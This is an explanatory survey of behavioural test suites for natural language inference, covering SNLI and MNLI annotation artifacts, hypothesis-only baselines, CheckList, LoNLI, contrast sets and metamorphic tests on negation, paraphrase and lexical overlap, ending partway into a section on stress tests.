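# Behavioural test suites for natural language inference: negation, paraphrase and lexical overlap

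## Natural language inference and the CheckList method

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. A model answers with one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means that it is false, and neutral means that the premise does not settle whether it is true. Some of the literature calls the task "recognising textual entailment". Researchers adopted it as a measure of language understanding because a model needs to handle word meaning, grammar, negation and a fair amount of common sense to get it right in general, and because one-word answers are easy to score.

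Behavioural test suites for NLI are sets of sentence pairs that researchers have written or altered to test a model. Researchers add a negation, reword a sentence or increase the number of words the two sentences share, then check whether the model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. The tests examine only the model's outputs. Researchers built these suites because they were concerned about ordinary test scores, a concern that began with how the two main datasets were created.

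### The two datasets

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They showed crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false.

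| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the first hypothesis has to be true. The second could be true or false, because we can't tell from the caption whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. The third is false because the dogs can't be running and sitting at the same time.

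That last step assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat, but neutral if there may be two boats. Without the assumption, almost the only contradictions would be between broad general claims. But if the assumption applied to any two sentences, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would contradict a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment. Tying each pair to one photo mostly avoids both problems. The labels are also looser than logical entailment, because the workers could use what they knew about the world.

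About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. For roughly a tenth of these, four other workers labelled the pair again, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people became the official one. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. This disagreement matters once models get close to a perfect score.

SNLI's captions are short and describe visible things. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs collected in a similar way, but with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the others. Premises average 22 words,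 compared with 14 in SNLI, and negation appears in 31% of the development pairs, compared with 5% in SNLI. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on matched MNLI when trained on each corpus separately.

### What the writing task left behind

People who have to write three sentences about every caption fall into easy habits. To contradict a caption, they often add "not" or "nobody", or say that everyone is asleep. To write an entailed sentence, they drop a few words or replace "dog" with "animal", and to write a neutral one, they add a reason or a purpose. These habits leave shortcuts in the data, which are surface cues that predict the label without being a reason for it.

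Two groups measured the effect by withholding the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, which represents a text by its words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network adapted from the NLI model InferSent. Without a premise there is nothing to infer from, so a classifier should do no better than always giving the most frequent label.

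| Data | Most frequent label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI matched | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% (development set) |
| MNLI mismatched | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% (development set) |

Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten datasets, and it clearly beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. On the other four datasets, three of which were built from pairs that people had only judged, the network did no better than the baseline. On one of the six, a dataset about the roles people and things play in events, the network's success reflects knowledge about the world more than a flaw in the data, because it could predict that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient"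 is false.

To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word *w* and label *l* the share

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

that is, how often a hypothesis containing the word carries the label. In SNLI "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, every time in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The photos mostly show people doing things, so a sleeping person contradicts nearly any caption.

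Gururangan and colleagues used a related statistic, pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They also traced some of the workers' habits to the instructions. The dogs-in-a-field example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), and the workers then produced many more of all three. No single word explains the 67%, since even the most informative words are fairly rare. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has about nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

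Negation is also linked to contradiction in MNLI, though more weakly. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the development pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third expected by chance. Predicting contradiction from a negation is therefore often right, but a negation does not in itself make a pair contradictory. For example, "The dogs are not asleep" contains "not" but follows from the premise about the running dogs.

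The other well-known cue, lexical overlap, involves both sentences. It is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis is in the premise for 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, against 0.2% of the rest. Since the three labels are about equally frequent, about 96% of hypotheses with full overlap are entailed. These hypotheses make up only about 3% of the corpus, but a model can learn a more general rule from them, that shared words mean entailment. The HANS test set targets that rule.

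*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference (2024)* describes the same experiment on hypotheses written by language models, and classifiers without the premise again did well. The problem therefore seems to come from writing a sentence to fit a label, not from hurried crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so language models may share patterns of their own. On SNLI, the top contradiction cues of a hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference (2026)* are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

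### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

Researchers usually score a model by benchmark accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples held back from the same source as the training data. In SNLI, the training and held-back pairs come from the same pool of workers under the same instructions, so "nobody" goes with contradiction in both. A model that has learned this association gains as many points as one that has learned what "nobody" means.

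Gururangan and colleagues showed how much this could affect accuracy by splitting each test set in two. They put the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise into an Easy set and the rest into a Hard set. They then tested three strong NLI models of the day, giving them both the premise and the hypothesis. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On matched MNLI it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

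They concluded that such models rely heavily on shortcuts. The split supports that conclusion, though imperfectly. The Hard set contains pairs whose cues are missing or misleading, so any model that gives the cues some weight will lose points there, and the pairs may also be harder in themselves. DIIN's accuracy of 72.7% is also about twice what guessing would give, which means that it used the premise.

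Easy pairs also have some value. "Animal" does follow from "dog", and a model that answers correctly may have done so for the right reason. Gururangan and colleagues make this point when they explain why deleting the Easy pairs would not solve the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

High accuracy on one NLI benchmark may not carry over to another. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, where it reached 60.7%, 26 points below the same model trained on SNLI. Some of that gap must come from the odd language of SNLI's captions. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions? (2026)* reports a larger gap for a small model trained on SNLI with its sentences converted to graphs. The model scored 89.7% on SNLI but between 28.5% and 33.0% on ANLI (Adversarial NLI), which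 is at or below chance. People wrote ANLI's examples to make good NLI models fail, so a low score was likely, but the SNLI score gave almost no indication of how the model would do on ANLI.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues from evidence of this kind that language models match patterns more than they reason. His evidence on NLI is weak support for a claim about models in 2026. It consists mainly of tests of BERT, a language model from 2018, and a 2024 study in which a fine-tuned model lost only about two points when moved between branches of computer science.

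Even benchmark figures are scarce for those models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that of all the big language model releases only GPT-3's had reported an NLI score, and Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, still call such reports scarce. Fine-tuned models, which have had further training on NLI examples, score slightly above 90%. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, measured 93.1% on SNLI and 90.6% on MNLI for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model design. Prompted models, which are general language models given the question in plain words, score lower. Aluguvelly's figures for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, are 87.9% and 82.6%, and Dikaios and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, got about 67% on MNLI. None of these models is close to the frontier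 of late 2026, so the gap is little guide to what the strongest current models would score. Part of the gap may also arise because fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' habits, which a prompted model has had less chance to learn. In any case, scores don't have much room to rise. When Madaan and colleagues read through 40 MNLI answers that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, they found that every one of the pairs was open to some interpretation.

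### CheckList

If a model can score well by using shortcuts, the obvious remedy is to write examples on which shortcuts and understanding give different answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general procedure called CheckList, with free software. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers routinely give a program chosen inputs and check its outputs without knowing the code. The same tests therefore work on any model, including a commercial one that outsiders can reach only over the internet.

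The tester fills in a matrix. Its rows are capabilities, things a model should be able to handle whatever its task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to begin with:

- vocabulary and parts of speech
- taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and the like)
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
- named entities
- fairness
- order in time
- negation
- coreference (which "she" is meant)
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
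- logic

The columns are three types of test. A cell can hold several tests or none, and the grid's main use is to remind people of checks they would otherwise forget.

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple labelled examples aimed at one ability. For negation in NLI, a tester might take the premise "Maria is a nurse, not a pilot" and the hypothesis "Maria is not a pilot", with the label entailment. Replacing the name and the jobs with slots gives a template, "{NAME} is a {JOB1}, not a {JOB2}", and 20 names and 10 jobs yield 1,800 different pairs. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will fail them all. The choice of template matters a great deal, because the same model would get a perfect score if the premises were like "Maria is a pilot", which makes contradiction the correct label. To help fill the slots, the CheckList software uses a language model to suggest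 words that fit, and the tester accepts or rejects them.

An **invariance test** makes a label-preserving change to the input, so the model's prediction should stay the same. For example, if "field" is changed to "meadow" in the premise about the dogs, the premise still entails "There are animals outdoors".

A **directional test** changes the input in a way that should change the prediction in a specified direction. For example, if the hypothesis is changed to "There are no animals outdoors", the prediction should change from entailment to contradiction.

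For each test, the tester reports a failure rate, the share of cases on which the model does not behave as expected. On a minimum functionality test, this is the share of wrong answers. On an invariance test, each case pairs an original with its changed version. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, so their failure rates can be lower than the flip rate, the share of cases on which the two labels differ.

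Unlike minimum functionality tests, invariance and directional tests can work without correct labels. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.7 can still check that a program gives the same value for sin(1.7) and sin(π − 1.7). If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

NLI offers relations of the same kind. Whatever the premise, a model that answers "entailment" for a hypothesis should answer "contradiction" for its exact denial, and a "neutral" should stay neutral. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' own checks used pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same. The order of the two can't matter, yet swapping them changed the prediction of two fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases. (In NLI only contradiction is symmetric in this way.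 Entailment usually runs in one direction.)

A test without labels can detect only inconsistency. A model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every invariance test, and one that always swaps entailment and contradiction satisfies the denial rule. Minimum functionality tests catch both failures, which is a good reason to use more than one type of test.

### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis (classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral), the Quora question pairs, and reading comprehension. They did not test NLI, but other researchers later built CheckList suites for it. The models they tested are from 2018 and 2019, so the figures are dated, but they explain why the method caught on.

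Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the cases in a simple negation test, with sentences such as "I didn't love the food". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Google, Microsoft and Amazon models failed between 90% and 100% of cases. A reading-comprehension model with a strong benchmark score failed every case in which the question contained a negation and the text did not. For example, it answered "Mark" when told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and asked who is not an actor.

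Ribeiro and colleagues' most relevant comparison for NLI is between BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on film reviews. On benchmark sentences containing a negation, the models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. On CheckList sentences with a negation at the end, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. On another set, where neutral words separate the negation from the word of praise, they failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the time. So accuracy on benchmark examples that contain a negation doesn't measure whether a model can handle negation, presumably because most of them contain enough other clues to the answer.

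Some of the failures are due more to the test than to the model. BERT and RoBERTa failed over 95% of the cases in which a sentence like "This aircraft is not private" should count as neutral. But as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, their training data had only positive and negative labels, so the models had no neutral examples to learn from. A failure rate also depends on which templates the tester wrote. It shows that a weakness exists, but not how often users will run into it.

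Ribeiro and colleagues checked twice whether the method helps people other than its inventors. In one case, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial sentiment models, which the team had already tested extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

In the second, more controlled study, eighteen people with some experience in the field had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. They were split into three equal groups. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those given both the list and the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2.

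Each group had only six people, and the participants rated their own bugs, although a new rater reached nearly the same totals. Much of the gain came from the list alone. Templates raised the number of cases per test from about 5 to about 200, but added less than one bug per person.

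## How a test suite for inference is built and labelled

A test suite starts with a narrow behaviour that the tester can state in one sentence, such as "works out which of two people a 'not' applies to". For example, any fluent reader of "Ana, but not Ben, is a baker" would conclude that Ana is a baker and Ben isn't. "Understands negation" is too broad, because a model could fail at it in dozens of ways.

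### A small suite, step by step

To turn that sentence into a template, the tester replaces the names and the job with slots, which gives the premise "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {JOB}". The hypothesis is about one of the two people or about a third, with or without a "not". That makes six patterns, and the tester can work out the label of each from the premise.

| Person in the hypothesis | "... is a baker" | "... is not a baker" |
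|---|---|---|
| Ana (NAME1) | entailment | contradiction |
| Ben (NAME2) | contradiction | entailment |
| Chloe (NAME3) | neutral | neutral |

The word lists contain four names (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev) and three jobs (baker, doctor, engineer). The software can fill the premise in 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways without repeating a name, and it must write "an" before "engineer". If the tester picks a third person for each premise, the six patterns yield 216 pairs, 72 for each label.

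The six patterns are designed to make shortcuts fail. A model that predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not" gets only a third of those pairs right. The hypotheses about Ana and Ben use only words from their premises, so a model that takes full overlap to mean entailment gets half of them right. The hypothesis alone doesn't help predict the label, because each of the two wordings appears equally often with all three labels.

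The tester works out the label for each template once, and it applies to every filling. This saves labelling work, but a careless filling can make the label wrong. If the list of names contained both "Ben" and "Benjamin", a hypothesis about Benjamin might be about Ben. Some templates also need a condition on what goes into the slots. For example, if the premise gives the distances from one city to two others, the software has to compare the numbers to determine whether "nearer" or "farther" makes the hypothesis true.

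The 216 pairs are a minimum functionality test. For an invariance test, the tester changes the job in both sentences from "baker" to "doctor" and expects the same prediction. For a directional test, the tester swaps the two names in the premise, giving "Ben, but not Ana, is a baker". This changes the hypothesis "Ben is a baker" from a contradiction to an entailment. Both versions of the premise contain the same words, so a model that only counts shared words or looks for "not" will give the same answer for both and fail.

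Finally, people label a sample of the pairs without seeing the expected labels. A sample with a few pairs from every template is more informative than a random draw from the whole suite, because pairs built from the same template are so alike.

Testing a prompted model also requires choosing how to word the question. Aluguvelly told GPT-4o-mini to output exactly one word, one of the three labels, and set the temperature to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, also keep the prompt identical for an original and its changed version. Otherwise, a different answer might result from the change in the question rather than the change in the sentences.

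### LoNLI, a CheckList suite for inference

Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, built and labelled a large test suite from templates. Their first version had 194 templates and 184,000 examples. They expanded it in *LoNLI* (2021) to 363 templates and 363,000 examples. Both versions cover 17 capabilities.

Tarunesh and colleagues started from TaxiNLI, a classification of the kinds of reasoning that MNLI examples require, rather than CheckList's own list of capabilities, which they thought mixed broad categories with narrow ones. TaxiNLI has three main groups: linguistic, logical and knowledge-based. Its makers had dropped numerical reasoning because MNLI rarely needs it, but Tarunesh and colleagues put it back. They also added a fourth group for pragmatics, which covers what a speaker takes for granted or implies.

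The three researchers couldn't extract templates from existing datasets, since a real example usually calls for several kinds of reasoning at once. One of them wrote all the templates by hand, and the other two checked them. For each capability, the writer first listed its phenomena. Those for the comparison capability, for example, were whether two things can be compared at all, comparatives ("taller"), superlatives ("tallest"), and comparatives and superlatives together. The writer then made several templates for each phenomenon by reordering the sentences or changing the number of people. The later version took close to 40 hours, or about seven minutes per template.

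Phenomena that were hard to put into a template needed an outside resource or were left out. Cause and effect was difficult, so those templates rely on matching verbs, as in "Fiona taught Ruth mathematics" and "Ruth learnt mathematics from Fiona". Tarunesh and colleagues found paraphrase even harder to test on its own, because many pairs in existing paraphrase collections don't strictly entail each other and the two sentences often differ in vocabulary as well as grammar. Their syntax templates test ellipsis instead ("Kevin is a politician and Steve is too"), so a good score on LoNLI is little evidence that a model can handle paraphrase.

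For the check, two annotators labelled five random examples from each template, 970 in the first version and 1,815 in the later one. Both versions report an agreement of 0.81, measured by kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs the annotators agreed on, and p_e is the share they would have agreed on by chance. If each annotator used the three labels equally often, p_e would be one third, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed on about 87% of the pairs.

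Kappa measures whether the annotators agreed with each other, not whether the template's label is right. In one template, toothpaste and eyeliner are on a table and Jane asks for the eyeliner. The hypothesis is that she did not ask for the toothpaste. The suite expects entailment, but the annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. An example in the later version names two children of Susan. The label for the hypothesis that she has at least two is "contradiction", and the annotators agreed fully. That hypothesis follows from the premise, so either the label or the printed sentence is wrong.

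### What the models scored

All the models had been fine-tuned on MNLI, and the last one on three other datasets as well. The models date from 2018 to 2020, so the results do not show how current models perform.

| Model | MNLI test | Suite average | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-base | 82.2% | 54.6% | both versions |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 59.4% | both versions |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2% | 68.2% | both versions |
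| DeBERTa-large | 91.3% / 91.1% (matched / mismatched) | 69.9% | later version |
| RoBERTa-large, also trained on SNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 91.0% | 71.1% | later version |

Adding 169 templates would be unlikely to leave three averages unchanged to one decimal place. Weighting the first version's score for each capability by the number of examples also reproduces BERT's 59.4% and RoBERTa's 68.2%. The shared figures therefore almost certainly describe the 194-template suite.

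BERT's average is even weaker than it looks. Neutral examples are hard to generate by rule, so the later version has few of them, and roughly equal numbers of entailment and contradiction examples. If the first version is similar, a model that always answered "entailment" would get nearly half of the examples right.

The average also hides a great deal of variation between capabilities. These are some of the scores from the first version:

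| Capability | Templates | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 8 | 96% | 100% |
| Presupposition ("Sarah's brother is jolly" implies that she has one) | 17 | 93% | 99% |
| Cause and effect | 6 | 70% | 93% |
| Negation | 7 | 67% | 67% |
| "And", "or" and "respectively" | 27 | 64% | 70% |
| Time | 24 | 47% | 61% |
| Numbers | 12 | 31% | 53% |
| Space | 8 | 53% | 36% |
| Implicature (what a speaker implies without stating) | 19 | 30% | 35% |

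RoBERTa was no better than BERT at negation and was worse at spatial reasoning, although it scored almost six points higher on MNLI. Its overall average also depends on how many templates the writer happened to write for each capability. If the 17 capabilities counted equally, RoBERTa would score about 71% instead of 68%, while BERT would stay at about 59%.

Some of the low scores on implicature may come from the labels. In logic, "some of the balls are purple" is neutral towards "all of the balls are purple", since "some" is compatible with "all". In conversation, most people would take "some" to mean "not all" and label the pair a contradiction. The models' answers matched the logical reading on some templates and the conversational reading on others. That is inconsistent, but a single set of labels can't show which reading a model ought to follow.

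The failures on "respectively" are easier to interpret. Given the premise that Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively, RoBERTa tended to predict entailment whichever country the hypothesis gave for a person. When the hypothesis contained "not", it tended to predict contradiction, even for "Margaret is not from Russia", which is true. RoBERTa would have looked competent if the suite had included only the half of the templates whose labels matched these tendencies. The suite revealed both tendencies because it had templates with and without "not", each with both labels.

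### One template, very different accuracies

The premise in the small suite about Ana and Ben comes from LoNLI. Tarunesh and colleagues paired "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}" with the hypothesis "{NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}", which it always contradicts. The models did badly on these pairs overall, as one would expect if they relied on word overlap. But BERT's accuracy varied widely with the profession. In the first version, it was 0% for "engineer", 9% for "dancer", 80% for "doctor" and 92% for "professor".

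The reasoning is the same for an engineer as for a professor. The later version also splits the results by the gender of the names, with 100 examples for each combination. For "politician", BERT was right 2% of the time with men's names and 35% with women's. The choice of adjective had a similar effect in a different template, where one person is "big", the other is "bigger", and the hypothesis is that the second is bigger than the first. BERT scored about 0% with "big" and 99% or more with "creepy", and the gender of the names hardly mattered in this template.

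Tarunesh and colleagues count a template as passed if a model gets more than 80% of its examples right and as failed if it gets less than 20% right. Under that rule, a tester who had listed only professors would have concluded that BERT could handle "but not", and one who had listed only engineers and poets would have concluded that it could not. Because the choice of words can change the result, a tester should report accuracy for each word as well as for the template.

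A middling accuracy on a template is a warning sign, because every example from the template needs the same reasoning. A model that can do that reasoning should get nearly all the examples right, and one that can't should usually make the same mistake each time. In the first version, BERT scored between 20% and 80% on 58 of the 194 templates, and RoBERTa did so on 28. Because the models were this unpredictable, that version also includes an experiment on how well people can guess their answers.

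The invariance test from the small suite would have detected the problem without any labels. Replacing "engineer" with "professor" in both sentences should not change the prediction, but with BERT it often would have.

### When the answer ought to change

A suite needs directional tests as well as invariance tests, because a model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every invariance test. On the small suite, such a model would fail 0% of the tests that change the jobs. But it would fail 100% of the tests that swap the two names in a premise when the hypothesis is about one of them, because the answer has to change.

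A model can label ordinary examples correctly but fail to respond to small edits. Its benchmark accuracy is high, and it passes the invariance tests because its answer stays the same after the edit. It fails only when an edit changes the correct label.

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) tested three models trained on SNLI: ESIM, DAM and a simpler model they call a conditional encoder. They took pairs from the training data in which the premise contained one word and the hypothesis contained a related word, then swapped the two words.

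Swapping opposite words between the premise and the hypothesis doesn't change the label. A football match at sunset contradicts one at sunrise, whichever is the premise. The label can change when the swap involves a broader and a narrower word. Siblings on a footbridge are on a bridge, but the reverse may not be true, so the swap turns entailment into neutral. This happened in about 42% of such pairs, which the researchers relabelled by hand.

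| Model | Opposites, before swap | Opposites, after swap | Broader and narrower words, before swap | After swap, where the label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 97.0% | 93.3% | 89.8% | 31.5% |
| DAM | 94.6% | 94.6% | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| Conditional encoder | 82.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% | 27.1% |

Judged on the opposites alone, DAM is perfectly robust and ESIM nearly so. But on examples where the label changed, ESIM and the conditional encoder did slightly worse than random guessing among three labels, which Sanchez Carmona and colleagues call insensitivity.

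To check whether models' good results on opposites also came from repeating their answer to the original pair, researchers replaced one of the opposites with a word close in meaning to the other. For example, "An elderly woman on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but changing "young" to "aged" makes the pair neutral. In one set of 294 such label-changing edits, ESIM made 131 errors, and in 100 of them it gave the same answer as it had for the original pair.

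Other evidence suggested that the models hadn't learned that opposites work both ways. DAM got 98% of the swapped pairs right when the training data contained the two words in their swapped order and 50% when it didn't, though there were only 40 pairs whose swapped order was missing from the training data.

All the original pairs came from the training data, which probably made the models more likely to repeat a memorised answer. The models also date from 2016 and 2017, but the lesson for test design still applies. A low failure rate on an invariance test is evidence of a good model only if the model also changes its prediction when similar edits change the label.

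### Contrast sets

Testers can edit real examples by hand to change their labels. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset do this before releasing it. The builders take a test example and make small changes that usually alter its label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because most of the wording stays the same, any shortcut in the original is still there, but it now gives the wrong label.

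The main measure for contrast sets is consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels every member correctly, including the original. If every set contains a change of label, a model that always gives the same label has a consistency of zero, as does one whose label doesn't change when an example is edited.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. These don't include SNLI or MNLI, but they do include BoolQ, a fairly similar task in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original BoolQ test and 71.1% on the edited examples, with a consistency of 59.0%. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited examples, with a consistency of 77.8%. The two consistency figures aren't directly comparable, because a model must answer the original and all its edited versions correctly, and a BoolQ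 set has about five edited examples while a film-review set has only one.

To check whether the edited examples were harder, the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On one reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so part of the models' drop in score there may be because the edited examples were harder.

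Most edits took between one and three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand examples. LoNLI took about as long to produce 363,000 examples. The edited sentences are natural, though, and an expert has considered every label.

Gardner and colleagues doubted in 2020 that software could replace the people who write contrast sets. Rules can reword a sentence or replace a word with a synonym, but making an edit that reliably changes the label usually requires a system that can already do the task. They also advised against showing the writers a model's answers while they worked, because the examples would then drift towards that model's weaknesses. They noted that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, since nobody can write every edit.

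### Templates, edited examples and generated text

Templates give the tester the most control and are the easiest way to produce two premises with the same words and opposite meanings. But the sentences can be odd. One LoNLI premise places Manchester 67 miles from "Pittsburg" and 27 miles from Kansas. A model should reason from the premise as given, but if it gets the answer wrong, the strange geography may be the cause.

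LoNLI's 363,000 examples come from 363 patterns, so they are much less varied than one would expect from the total. A thousand examples from one pattern give a precise estimate of accuracy on that pattern, but almost no information about accuracy on other ways of phrasing the same thing.

An experiment in the later version shows how regular the suite's text is. After Tarunesh and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 2% of the suite, it labelled nearly all the held-out examples correctly. When they left one capability out of the training data, accuracy on that capability averaged only 65%. Training on a single capability could also raise scores on unrelated ones. Numerical reasoning improved by about 13 points on average and spatial reasoning by about 10, with wide variation, although the training templates contained hardly anything relevant. The model was apparently learning quirks of the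 suite, so a high score is weak evidence of reasoning ability if a model has trained on the templates.

Editing existing examples avoids stilted text but makes the labels less certain. Cho and colleagues searched the literature for metamorphic rules, the kind that invariance and directional tests are based on. They found 191 in 44 papers, ten of them for NLI, and tried 36 on four language tasks. For NLI they used 1,000 pairs from SNLI. They used ordinary code for simple edits, such as adding a typing error, and a language model, Hermes 2, for harder ones, such as paraphrases. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 itself.

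Across all tasks and models, 18% of the tests ended in a failure. The researchers read 937 of these failures and judged only about 60% to be real; faulty tests caused the rest. The earlier *AEON* (2022), a method for judging the quality of such test cases, addressed a similar problem. In its experiments, standard editing tools produced 8,000 cases for three tasks including NLI, and 3,262 of them counted as model errors before the cases themselves were checked.

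A general rule can go wrong on NLI. One of the 36 rules requires the model's answer to change when a word is replaced with its opposite. But a neutral pair may well stay neutral, and a model that correctly gives the same label then fails the test. Other rules are too weak. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, but the rule that Cho and colleagues took from the literature only requires the model not to answer "contradiction" for A and C. The models almost never broke this rule, but a model that answered "neutral" would also have passed.

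Language models can also write the pairs from scratch. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave four of them the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had followed, and checked 300 of the resulting pairs from each by hand. This is how often they agreed with the intended label:

| Writer | All pairs | Entailment pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI crowdworkers | 92.7% | 87% |
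| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 62% |

GPT-4 was about as reliable as the crowdworkers, and newer models may well do better. All the writers had the most trouble with entailment, where it is easy to add a detail that the premise doesn't support. The generated text was also repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, mostly as a convenient way to contradict a caption. Classifiers again did well without the premise, scoring 86% to 96% on the sets from GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. If a suite were written this way without further checks, models could score well on it by using the shortcuts it is meant to detect.

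More recent work combines generation with an outside check on the labels. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses ProverQA, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model writes the stories and a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, validates the reasoning. But the prover works on a formal version of each story, so an English sentence that doesn't quite match its formula can still get the wrong label.

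*CxMP* (2026), a benchmark on the meaning of grammatical constructions, still uses templates, and a language model only fills them in. In one template, a person does something to another person "with" an object, and the paired sentence, which should follow from the first, is that the first person provided the object. The model then judges whether the two sentences in each pair match in meaning, and only the pairs it approves count towards the score. This removes many bad fillings with little effort, but it may also remove good pairs that the model has misjudged, which are likely to be the ones that are hard for other language models.

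## Appending clauses that should not change the answer

Rewriting a sentence pair usually leaves some doubt about whether its old label still applies. Adding a clause that is always true, such as "and true is true", avoids most of that doubt. A tester can add the clause to every pair in a benchmark automatically and keep the existing labels. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) did this with MNLI's development data in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, and other researchers have since reused or imitated their test sets.

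### What the best model got wrong

Naik and colleagues started by examining a sample of 100 pairs that a network by Nie and Bansal had labelled wrongly. The network was the best MNLI model of the kind that encodes each sentence separately. The researchers attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap, 13% to negation and 12% to missing knowledge of the world. Another 6% of the pairs were unclear even to people. Antonyms, numbers, long premises and bad grammar accounted for smaller shares, and the researchers could find no cause for 26% of the errors.

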